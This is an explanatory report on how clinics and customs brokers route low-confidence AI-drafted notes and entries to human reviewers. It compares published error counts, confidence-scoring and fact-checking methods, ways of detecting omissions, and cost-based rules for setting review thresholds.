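# Human review of low-confidence AI summaries in clinical and logistics documents: design, time limits and how many errors reviewers catch

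## AI summaries, their errors and the review step

Clinics, hospitals, freight forwarders and customs brokers use AI systems to draft documents that staff once wrote. In a clinic, the system may be an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In freight, it is more often a document reader, which copies values from invoices and bills of lading into a customs entry or shipping record. Both make mistakes, so a person usually checks the draft before it takes effect, either all of it or only the parts the system marks as doubtful.

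How much protection review gives depends on how many errors the drafts contain, how many of those errors the system marks, and how many the reviewer then finds. Researchers have published many counts of errors in clinical drafts, and these vary widely.

### From source to release

An AI scribe transcribes the consultation, and a language model rewrites the transcript as a structured clinical note with headings such as history, examination and plan. Errors can enter at either step. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe a patient who took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps but whose draft note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody in the consultation had mentioned.

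Some systems then attach a confidence score, a number expressing how likely a passage or field is to be correct. The model may state this number itself, or the system may derive it from disagreement between two models or from other signals. Suppose the medication line scores 62 and the clinic has set its threshold at 80. Because the score is below the threshold, the system flags the line, which sends it to a reviewer. The clinician checks the line against the transcript, changes nifedipine back to ibuprofen and signs. The signature releases the note into the patient's record, where the next prescriber will probably take it as fact. If the line had scored 91, the system would not have flagged it, and the correction would have depended on the clinician questioning a drug name that looked ordinary.

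A customs entry starts with a commercial invoice, on paper or as an image, which the importer uploads for software to read. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a study of financial documents, includes the instructions its researchers gave the models. For every field a model finds in the page image, it must return the exact printed text and a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers added rules for amounts because models commonly confuse the net total, the gross total and the amount due.

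For example, the model might put an invoice's total before tax into the gross field with a confidence of 71, and the software copies the figure into the draft entry. If the threshold is 85, the software flags the field, and a customs broker opens the invoice, corrects the total and files the entry. The wrong figure goes forward unflagged if the threshold is 70.

In the United States, the person at that last step generally needs a licence. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, summarises a January 2026 ruling by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) against an unlicensed foreign company. According to Diaz Trade Law's *Even AI Needs a License*, the company's platform matched importers with brokers, read entry data off shipping documents, suggested tariff subheadings and registered new importers. The document reader was one of the parts that counted as "customs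 business", which by statute includes preparing any part of a document that someone will eventually file (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*). Brokers must exercise "responsible supervision and control", which the federal regulations (eCFR) define as the degree of supervision needed to conduct customs business properly. The definition does not specify how closely a broker must check a field that the software filled in and did not flag.

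A customs entry is a set of boxes, each holding a value that a reviewer can compare with one spot on one page. A clinical note, by contrast, is prose. One sentence may contain four facts, one of them wrong, and the evidence for that one may be eleven minutes into a recording.

### Hallucination, omission, flag recall, catch rate

A hallucination is a statement in an AI draft that its source does not support, such as the nifedipine. The term also covers distortions of what people said. In another consultation from Fox and colleagues, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. The net total in the gross field is also a hallucination, because the invoice does not support it as a gross total.

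Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, split hallucinations into four kinds: fabrications, which have no basis in the transcript; negations, which contradict a clinically relevant fact; causality errors, which state a cause that the transcript does not give; and contextual errors, which mix unrelated topics.

An omission is important content of the source that is missing from the draft. Fox and colleagues give the example of a clinician who asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note recorded a new prescription and no allergy status. In freight, an omission might be a purchase order number that is on the invoice but not in the draft entry.

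Confidence scores work poorly for omissions because there is no passage to score. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* instructs the model to leave out any field that is absent from the page. A field the model overlooked therefore also comes back with no value and no score, so a confidence threshold cannot catch it. This may do little harm on a form, where an empty box is easy to see. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, a paper on extracting fields from business documents, even argues that a silently wrong value is more dangerous than a visibly absent one. But an omission from a clinical note is harder to notice, because the missing sentence leaves no gap on the page.

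Flag recall is the share of true errors that the system flags. Catch rate is the share of errors shown to a reviewer that the reviewer finds and corrects. In a hypothetical batch of drafts with 40 errors, the system flags 28, so flag recall is 70%. The reviewer corrects 21 of those 28, so the catch rate is 75%. Nineteen errors remain when the drafts go out, 12 because the system did not flag them and 7 because the reviewer did not correct them.

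Nearly half of the errors in this batch survive, though someone who hears a vendor quote the 75% could reasonably conclude that a quarter do.

### Three arrangements

Organisations place the reviewer in one of three ways, and it helps to give them names.

In *full review*, a person checks everything without hints from the system. When people talk about clinicians "signing off" on AI notes, they usually mean this kind of review. If the catch rate is C, the share of errors that remain is 1 − C.

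Under *flagged-only review*, a person checks only what the system flags. The rest is released without a human check, which is called straight-through processing. Kumar recommends this for business documents, with high-confidence fields automated and the others sent to people. *MADP* (2026), another document pipeline, has several models read the same page. Agreement raises the confidence score, and disagreement makes the system flag the field for a person. If R is flag recall (the share of errors the system flags) and C is the share of flagged errors that reviewers catch, the share of errors that survive is 1 − R × C. Even a perfect reviewer can't reduce that below 1 − R, because unflagged errors never reach a person. In *MADP*, those would include any case where the models agree on the same wrong value.

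In *guided review*, a person checks everything and uses the flags to decide where to look hardest. If the reviewer catches flagged errors at rate F and unflagged errors at rate U, the share of errors that survives is 1 − [R × F + (1 − R) × U]. A customs broker does guided review when they answer for the whole entry and use the flags to decide where to spend time. Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to read a few parts of every note closely: allergies and medication, any examination recorded as done, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the clinician spoke aloud, and plans recorded as already carried out. Following this advice is also a form of guided review, but it needs no scoring.

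Guided review could miss more errors than full review, even though it adds information and takes nothing away. Suppose flag recall is still 70%, and a reviewer without flags catches 75% of all errors and misses 25%. With flags, the reviewer catches 85% of the flagged errors but checks the rest less carefully and catches only 30% of the unflagged ones. The reviewer then misses 31.5% of all errors. These figures are made up, but they illustrate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Whether this bias is strong enough in practice to make guided review worse than full review is an empirical question.

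Flagged-only review can also catch more errors than full review if reviewers catch few errors when reading whole documents but most errors when the system directs them to a single field. If the system flags 70% of errors and reviewers catch 75% of those, flagged-only review catches 52.5% of all errors, and full review must exceed that rate to do better.

The case for reviewing only flagged fields depends on how accurate the unflagged ones are. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy in the top confidence band, 25.8 points above the base rate, which implies a base rate of 73.3%. That still leaves about nine wrong fields in every thousand that nobody will review. Whether this is acceptable depends a good deal on whether the field is an invoice number or a declared value.

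### How often drafts are wrong

Asgari and colleagues ran the largest sentence-by-sentence check. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of consultations, most of them mock primary-care visits, in 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. Fifty doctors took part, with two checking each note against its transcript and a senior clinician settling disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the doctors marked 1,712 (3.45%) as omitted from the notes.

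The doctors also marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. They rated 44% of the hallucinations as major but only 16.7% of the omissions, and the researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of individual errors, but there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. Omissions made up more than three quarters of the major errors, so a reviewer who read the note only for false statements would have missed most of them.

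Error counts also varied widely between set-ups, which the averages don't show. A structured prompt produced 4 major hallucinations over 25 notes. When the researchers had the model list the facts before writing the note, it produced 25 major hallucinations. One of the best configurations produced 2, with no major omissions. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, several generations behind what clinics can buy now, and every author worked for Tortus AI, whose product prompts served as the baseline.

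Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes in the summer of 2026 and collected 565 notes. The consultations were recorded, simulated or scripted, and none involved real patients. AI models flagged 13,678 possible errors in the notes, and an importance filter cut these to 5,898. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, with a third model to break ties. After this step, 618 possible errors remained, in 177 notes (31.3% of the total).

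Some of that comes from the design, because the scribes had no patient record. When a name was inaudible on the recording, they tended to fill one in anyway. One note named the patient "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a verified failure falls to 24.8%. The remaining failures are not trivial. For example, two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where no such examination was possible.

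The median note had no findings and the worst had 18, so a reviewer will see a run of clean drafts and then a bad one.

AI models both found and judged the errors, so the human checks on them matter. A physician on the research team, judging blind, upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Those samples are small, and the researchers note that both clinicians called almost everything they saw a genuine error, so they may have been accepting whatever they were given to check. The researchers also sell evaluation tools, though they have released their prompts and findings for anyone to rerun.

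A third set of numbers comes from Canada, in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, had given every company bidding to supply AI scribes the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had assessed the notes that came back. The auditor went through their comments on the 20 vendors that won approval:

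- Nine systems made things up, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test order, or the finding "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of those had gaps in both.

All 20 products had at least one of these faults, and all 20 were approved. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, with no minimum score, and the approved vendors averaged 12 points out of 20 for it. Two recordings are too few to give an error rate, but they show that each product can fail on a fairly ordinary conversation, even under conditions that favoured the vendors. The companies generated the notes offline, and the auditor noted that only a signed promise stopped them from running a recording several times or tidying the result.

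The government responded by pointing to the review step. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, told reporters that the errors arose in testing, not in use with doctors (Futurism), and that doctors make the final decisions on matters such as prescriptions (CP24, 2026). About 5,000 Ontario doctors were using scribes by then. OntarioMD, which had helped with the procurement, had issued guidelines telling doctors to check the notes by hand. But the Auditor General of Ontario found that the software did not require anyone to confirm having done so, which left the province with no record of the checks the minister was relying on. The Auditor General recommended requiring confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether that was feasible for future purchases.

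Human notes also contain errors, so it would be unfair to judge AI scribes against a standard of perfection. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript, the clinicians produced fewer omissions and slightly more hallucinations than the model. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a larger comparison, a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote up the same five visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them, and the human notes scored higher for all five visits. The raters scored quality rather than counting errors, so the study doesn't show which kind of note contains more false statements.

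### Why the counts disagree

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Some of that range reflects differences in software quality, but a good part comes from how researchers count hallucinations.

The reported error rate depends on whether it is counted per sentence or per note. The notes in Asgari and colleagues averaged 29 sentences. If hallucinations fell on sentences at random, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put at least one in 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29, or about 35%, of the notes. A report could then describe the same drafts as having hallucinations in "one sentence in 68" or "one note in three". Real errors cluster, so the true share of notes would be lower. The 35% is close to the 31.3% in Fox and colleagues, but this does not mean that the studies agree, because they counted different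 things in different notes. Fox and colleagues refuse on principle to compare per-note rates with per-sentence rates.

The 3.45% omission rate is a percentage of all sentences in the transcript, including greetings and small talk, so it is not the share of relevant facts that the notes lost. It amounts to nearly four omitted sentences per note.

The standard of judgement is harder to see and affects the numbers more. Fox and colleagues measured its effect directly by having the same model judge the same evidence under two instructions, using 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of their notes. Under the strict instruction, the model was to refute a candidate if doing so was at all defensible, and whenever it was in doubt. Under the lenient one, it was to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.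 They also had stored verdicts from the rest of the panel.

| Who judged, and how | Candidate errors verified | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel with tiebreak, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Only the instruction changed between the first row and the last. The lenient judge verified all 134 errors that the full panel had verified, plus 889 more. Much of the difference comes from problems such as text under the wrong heading, which the panel verified 4.3% of the time and the lenient judge 88.5% of the time. Misplaced text counts as a defect when a judge is asked whether someone should fix it, but it is easy to excuse when the judge is told to look for an excuse.

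Fox and colleagues say that neither figure is the true rate, and it is hard to see what would make either one true. The physician author and the independent clinician also saw 13 candidates, mixed in with the verified findings, that the panel had rated important but rejected. They judged all 13 to be real errors, which suggests their standard is nearer the lenient end, though 13 items is a small sample.

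Other teams' error rates have also varied with the definition of an error and the method of review. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's researchers who cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inference as supported by the source. At another vendor, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. Results can be close when studies use the same unit. A UC Davis pilot, in which physicians checked their own AI drafts, found accidental omissions in 18% of notes, compared with 15.4% in the census.

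All of these counts describe drafts, and Fox and colleagues state that they did not measure what a signing clinician would have caught. Any measured catch rate would also depend on the standard used to count errors. If a reviewer of those 115 notes corrected the 134 errors that the strict panel verified and changed nothing else, the catch rate would be 100% by the strict standard and 13% by the lenient one.

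## How a passage comes to be flagged as low confidence

Flag recall depends on whether wrong passages get lower confidence scores than correct ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct passage scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every correct passage scores higher than every wrong one.

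### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and many commercial models return these numbers along with the text. To score a drug name or an invoice total, a system can average the logarithms of the token probabilities. If a drug name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, this average, converted back to a probability, is 0.73. That score looks acceptable even though the third token's probability is low, so some systems also record the minimum. Others record the entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens at each step.

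The model already computes these probabilities, so using them takes almost no extra computation. But they measure how predictable the text was, and predictable text can still be wrong. Kumar tested their average on fields that GPT-4o had extracted from business invoices, where about 27% of the fields were wrong, and got an AUC of 0.705. A proposed explanation is that many errors start in the document. If a scan is smudged, the model may copy a misread digit with high probability. In prose, a low probability may also reflect the choice of wording rather than doubt about the fact, because a model can word the same fact in many ways.

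An even simpler method is to ask the model to state its own confidence, which uses only a few extra tokens. In Kumar's test this did slightly worse than token probabilities, with an AUC of 0.692. *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, which tested two newer models on three sets of documents, found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.74. Models give high numbers to nearly everything. One model confused the sender of a document with its recipient and gave the wrong customer name a confidence of 95. It also mistook the date a page was printed for the date of issue, with a confidence of 94. The instructions may have contributed, since their sample answer contained a confidence of 90.

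### Agreement among repeated samples

A system can also run the same query several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and use the share of matching answers as the score. Five samples take five times as much compute as one and allow only six possible scores, from none matching to all five. Kumar measured an AUC of 0.744 for this method. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* it did no better than stated confidence, because sampling only exposes errors that change between attempts and misses consistent ones, such as reading the net total as the gross total every time.

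For prose there is a further difficulty, because two samples can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kumar credits to a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues, deals with this by grouping the samples by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Take the consultation in which a clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and suppose that a model asked for the dose gives three answers:

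- Paracetamol, up to 1 g four times a day.
- Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times daily.
- Paracetamol 500 mg four times a day.

The first two mean the same, so there are two groups, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3. In the simplest version of the method, the entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the groups:

−(2/3 × log₂ 2/3) − (1/3 × log₂ 1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

The result would be 0 if all three answers had the same meaning and 1.58 if they all had different meanings. A word-for-word comparison would also give 1.58 here. A value of 0.92 indicates that the answers disagree about the dose, so a system could flag the line.

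The method needs the extra samples and a model to decide which of them mean the same thing. Kumar considers it a poor fit for forms, where a value is right only if its characters match. Like plain sampling, it also misses errors that every sample repeats. If all three answers had halved the dose, the entropy would be 0, and the wrong line would get the best possible score.

### Checking each statement against the source

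A second model can instead read the draft and look for support in the source. VeriFact, a system from Stanford, does this for summaries of hospital stays, where the source is the patient's whole record. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into statements, either whole sentences or single claims.
2. It splits the other notes in the record in the same way and stores the results as facts.
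3. For each statement, a search retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts.
4. A model compares the statement with those facts and returns "Supported", "Not Supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "Not Addressed", with a reason.

One AI summary, for example, attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. The nursing notes recorded that staff had intubated the patient for a procedure, and VeriFact labelled the summary's claim "Not Supported". A hospital could show such verdicts to the reviewer as flags, or use them to revise the draft before anyone sees it.

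To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent more than 1,600 hours labelling statements from the summaries of 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each statement. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), was released in August and holds 13,070 statements. In the current result, published in *NEJM AI*, VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians was 93.2%, compared with 88.5% for the clinicians' highest agreement with one another (HLTH, *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records*, 2026).

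That comparison favors the system because its 93.2% is agreement with a label the team settled by discussion and majority vote, which evens out individual slips, while the clinicians' 88.5% is agreement with one another. In the 2025 version, the gap also depended on the unit of text. On whole sentences, VeriFact reached 92.7% and the clinicians 84.7%, but on single claims the figures were almost equal, at 88.8% and 88.5%.

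Most statements in an AI summary are supported, and clinicians generally agree about those, which raises overall agreement. Among AI-written claims that at least one clinician had marked "Not Supported", Chung and colleagues found that agreement between clinicians fell to 34%. Some of that drop comes from the selection, because a single stray label is enough to include a claim. Still, flags are meant to find these claims, and the clinicians who set the standard often disagreed about them.

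VeriFact's accuracy also depends on the search. Agreement in the best configuration fell from 92.7% to 72.8% when the search retrieved 5 facts per sentence instead of 50. If the search misses the relevant note, the judge may mark a true statement as unsupported, which wastes the reviewer's time.

Splitting can also go wrong. *FactEHR* compared how language models break down 2,168 clinical notes and found wide differences. Gemini produced mostly relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. VeriFact used a Llama model for this step. Given a sentence that listed several tests and findings, the model extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes.

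The checker performed worse on text written by people. When the only question was whether the record supported a claim, agreement was 89% for AI-written summaries and 79% for human-written ones, which often contain things the author knew but the record lacks. A clinician who edits a draft adds the same kind of material, so the checker may be less reliable after the edit.

Checking a summary with a model takes more computation than reading off probabilities, but much less time than a clinician would need. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, cites one that rated the quality of a summary in 22 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician. Developers can also use several judges, though each one adds computation. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* found that, in summaries of cancer research, fewer unsupported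 claims got through as the number of checking models rose.

### Two readings of the same page

ExtractConf, which Kumar presented in June 2026, has GPT-4o read each document twice under different instructions. In the "Hunter" reading, the model gets the name of a field and must fill it in, so it tends to invent values for fields that are missing or unclear. In the "Mapper" reading, it scans the whole page and lists the values it finds, so it tends to overlook inconspicuous ones. If Hunter returns a purchase order number and Mapper returns a different one or none, there is reason to doubt the field. Resampling either reading would not reveal this, because the model would repeat the same kind of mistake.

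The system feeds 40 signals into a classifier. Fourteen describe token probabilities and entropy in the two readings, and 12 describe how well character-recognition software could read the relevant text and match it to the answer. Two compare the values from the two readings. Seven describe where each reading found its value on the page and how sharp the image is there, and five encode the field type. Kumar trained the classifier on 1,072 labelled fields and tested it on 267 others, where it reached an AUC of 0.928.

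Much of that gain comes from the training. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.880 with the token signals alone, far above the simple average's 0.705. It did slightly better with the character-recognition signals alone, at 0.896, which fits the argument that errors start in the document. Adding the Mapper reading to all the other signals raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.928.

Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy for the top confidence band, described as the 80% of fields with the highest scores. Those two figures can't both be right. About 196 of the 267 test fields were correct, and 80% of 267 is 214, so even a perfect ranking would leave 18 wrong fields in that band and an accuracy of at most 91.6%. The 99.1% may well hold for a smaller band, but with so few test fields, it could mean one wrong field in about 110. The result does not justify a freight company releasing four fifths of its fields unchecked.

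*Perception, Layout, and Validation* supports the general approach with more data. It combined image quality, the position of a value on similar past documents, content rules and agreement with a second model from a different developer. The AUC rose to between 0.91 and 0.997, although this method too needed labelled training examples.

### What a score of 90 means

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A reviewer who sees a score of 90 also wants to know whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that 90% of items scored 90 are correct. The table shows an invented batch of 1,000 fields from a poorly calibrated system.

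| Score band | Fields | Average score | Actually correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 600 | 95 | 86% | 9 points |
| 80–89 | 200 | 85 | 70% | 15 points |
| 60–79 | 120 | 70 | 60% | 10 points |
| Below 60 | 80 | 45 | 50% | 5 points |

The scores imply 30 errors among the 600 fields in the top band, but there are 84. The average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of fields in each, is 10 percentage points, or 0.10. Researchers call this the expected calibration error.

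Confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating correct fields from wrong ones. If 73% of fields are correct and a system gives every field a score of 73, its calibration is perfect, but its scores can't help a reviewer find the errors. Kumar's results show a milder version of this. Agreement among five samples had a calibration error of only 0.075 but separated right from wrong poorly. ExtractConf separated them well, but its calibration error was 0.199.

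Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. A developer takes a set of labelled fields, compares their scores with the share that are correct, and fits a curve that converts one into the other. This cut ExtractConf's calibration error to 0.034 and left its AUC almost unchanged, at 0.926. If a wrong field scored higher than a correct one before the repair, the repair can't move it lower. The curve also has to suit the material, since Kumar found that numeric fields were well calibrated but free-text fields were overconfident at high scores. Such scores may therefore be overconfident on clinical prose too.

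### Errors that score well

Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated samples all come from the model being checked, so an error it makes confidently and consistently can pass all three checks. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, distinguish three sources of false statements. In confusion, the model has no clear answer and spreads probability across many options. In confabulation, it gives high probability to something plausible but false. In contamination, it has learned a falsehood from its training data. Entropy can detect confusion but often misses the other two.

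The CHECK system compares token probabilities across several models and separately checks the answer against a database of clinical trials. When the two results disagree, a person decides. The probability classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 on questions about trials, but this test was probably easier than judging a clinical note. Most of its true examples came from answers written with a good summary, and most of its false ones from answers written from a trial's title alone, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell those two situations apart.

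An outside source only helps if the source is right. Suppose the transcription software writes "nifedipine" instead of "ibuprofen" in a discussion of menstrual cramps. The language model copies the word, every sample repeats it, and a checker that compares the note with the transcript finds full support. To catch the error, a person or another program has to check the recording or notice that the drug makes no sense for cramps. VeriFact has the same weakness, because it treats the patient's record as true. Earlier notes can still contain a misdiagnosis that a clinician corrected in later ones, and the search may retrieve the earlier notes.

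### Omissions

None of these signals can detect an omission, because an omission leaves no words to score. VeriFact's developers acknowledge this limit in their own system. A vendor might try to close the gap by giving a model the transcript and the note and asking whether anything is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test of this approach. The same team conducted the census of 565 AI scribe notes, and their company runs an AI judge of this kind commercially.

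The team needed clinical notes with a known error. Public collections of consultations include notes by clinicians, but all 98 notes the team audited differed materially from their transcripts. The team therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note to match, and then made a copy with a single error. This produced 500 pairs of notes, with a fact missing from the copy in 298 and a fact added or altered in 202. Deleting a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed verification.

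Eight versions of an AI judge then scored the notes. They scored the copy below the clean note 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered content, but 50% to 63% of the time when it contained an omission. Ties counted as half, and chance is 50%.

In practice a judge is given one note, with no clean version to compare it with. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from noise. Two judges that answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the clean ones.

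The result depends partly on the model. A Gemini judge given the same instructions flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of clean ones. It too was much better at finding added content than missing content.

### Five remedies that did not work

Fox and colleagues tried five ways of improving the judge. Most changed how readily it flagged notes but didn't make it much better at choosing which ones to flag.

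- **Asking about completeness as well as accuracy.** Judges flagged more notes with omissions and more clean notes too.
- **Asking for a score from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no.** Judges flagged fewer of both.
- **Asking eight times and combining the answers.** This had the smallest effect on ranking.
- **Changing the wording.** The company's own judge had an instruction that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not help. An explicit request to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% with no more false alarms, but the judge was still flagging 12.1% of clean notes.
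- **Letting software rewrite the prompt.** One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points on the consultations used to select it and then did 2.3 points worse than the original on new ones.

According to the researchers, omissions are harder for a judge to find than false statements because an omission leaves no text in the summary to compare with the transcript. This suggested starting from the transcript instead and checking whether the summary includes what it says.

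### What recovered detection

The successful methods list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one is in the note, rather than asking what is missing. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this with three models. The first, which never sees the note, extracts about 39 facts per consultation. The second removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The third marks each fact as present, partly present or absent, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

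The second method came from one of the automatically rewritten prompts, which told the judge model to list the facts first and then check them one by one. The test settings had not allowed the model to reason before answering. When it was allowed to, the same prompt worked in a single call.

On a held-back set of pairs, an ordinary judge ranked 57% of omissions correctly. Giving it the pipeline's list raised this to only 63%, but requiring a separate verdict on each fact, with a similar list, raised it to 79%. A threshold on the average of those verdicts caught 7.6% of notes with omissions, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

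The table compares both methods with the best of the original eight judges. The right-hand columns come from 261 real notes in the team's earlier census, with the flagging rules unchanged.

| Method | Test notes with an omission flagged | Clean test notes flagged | Real notes with a verified omission flagged | Real notes with no verified error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
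| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Each flawed test note had one omission, so the first column is close to the share of omissions that were flagged. If reviewers checked only what was flagged, a perfect reviewer using the better method would release 63% of these notes without correcting the omission.

The pipeline costs $0.45 a note and the single prompt about $0.05. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, and shows the reviewer the transcript passage that contains it. The single prompt returns only a score, so when the score is below 10, the reviewer has to reread the whole note.

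The pipeline may have won because it works much as the researchers did when they built the test. Two results partly answer this concern. A cruder fact-checking recipe, which used its own prompts and a different model to extract the facts, ranked omissions about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which was which, and sided with the pipeline every time. However, the physician was a co-author of the paper, and no outside clinician has judged the output.

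In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians choose the key facts for a case, and several models vote on whether the summary contains them. The vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians more closely than a single expert did, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 compared with 0.67. The method suits product evaluation better than daily work, because a clinician who lists the key facts of every case has already done much of the summarising.

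The pipeline flagged none of the 57 cases in which a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, while the single prompt flagged four. For example, an allergy might be absent from the allergy list and appear only in the reasoning behind a prescription, where a hurried reader could miss it. The pipeline is also worse than an ordinary judge at detecting false statements, because an invented finding does not remove any real fact. A clinic using it would need a separate check for hallucinations. CARE, a system by Bedi and colleagues, has flags for both omissions and hallucinations.

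On the real notes, both methods caught more omissions but raised far more false alarms. Some of those alarms may be correct, because the census used a strict standard that did not count many smaller gaps as omissions. The rules also came from test notes that were complete except for one deliberate omission, whereas real notes have many gaps. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% of those with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others.

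## Choosing the threshold that sends work to a reviewer

To use confidence scores, an organisation must decide which scores send a draft to a reviewer. It can weigh the cost of a review against the loss the review would prevent. If it can't put a monetary value on that loss, it can instead set a limit on how many errors may go unflagged and look for a threshold that stays within that limit.

### When a review pays for itself

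Let p be the chance that an item contains an error, c the catch rate, L the loss from an uncaught error and k the cost of a review. On average a review prevents a loss of p × c × L, so it is worth doing when

p × c × L > k

Suppose a check costs $4 in broker time, and an uncaught error costs $400 in penalties and rework. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, checking a wrong summary saves an average of $240 (c × L), so review saves money when the chance of an error exceeds 4/240, or 1.7%. If they catch only a third, the break-even point rises to 3%.

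So reviewers who catch fewer errors should get fewer items. An organisation that overestimates how many errors its reviewers catch will send them too many. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, sets its threshold similarly and calculates the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly wage. But it counts every error sent to a reviewer as caught (c = 1), which would put the break-even point in the broker's case at 1%.

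The loss also differs from field to field, so a single threshold for the whole form won't suit every field. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and each review costs the same $4, an invoice number that would cost $20 to sort out if wrong is worth checking only when the chance of an error exceeds 33%. For a declared value with $4,000 at stake, the threshold is 0.17%.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, reaches the same conclusion from a slightly different rule. A field should go to a reviewer when its chance of being correct is below 1 − h − k/L, where h is the chance that the field is still wrong after review. The two rules agree if h equals p × (1 − c). An advantage of Lonkar's rule is that h can include mistakes the reviewer introduces. If 1% of fields are wrong after review, whatever the cause, the broker should check only fields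 with a chance of error above 2%, because below that a check costs more than it saves. Lonkar also points out that the loss depends on how the field is used. For example, a wrong date matters little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline.

Doctors have used this kind of reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived a lower probability of disease, below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and an upper one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. The cost rule gives only a lower threshold for drafts, but there is probably an upper one too, because at some error rate writing the note from scratch is quicker than repairing the draft.

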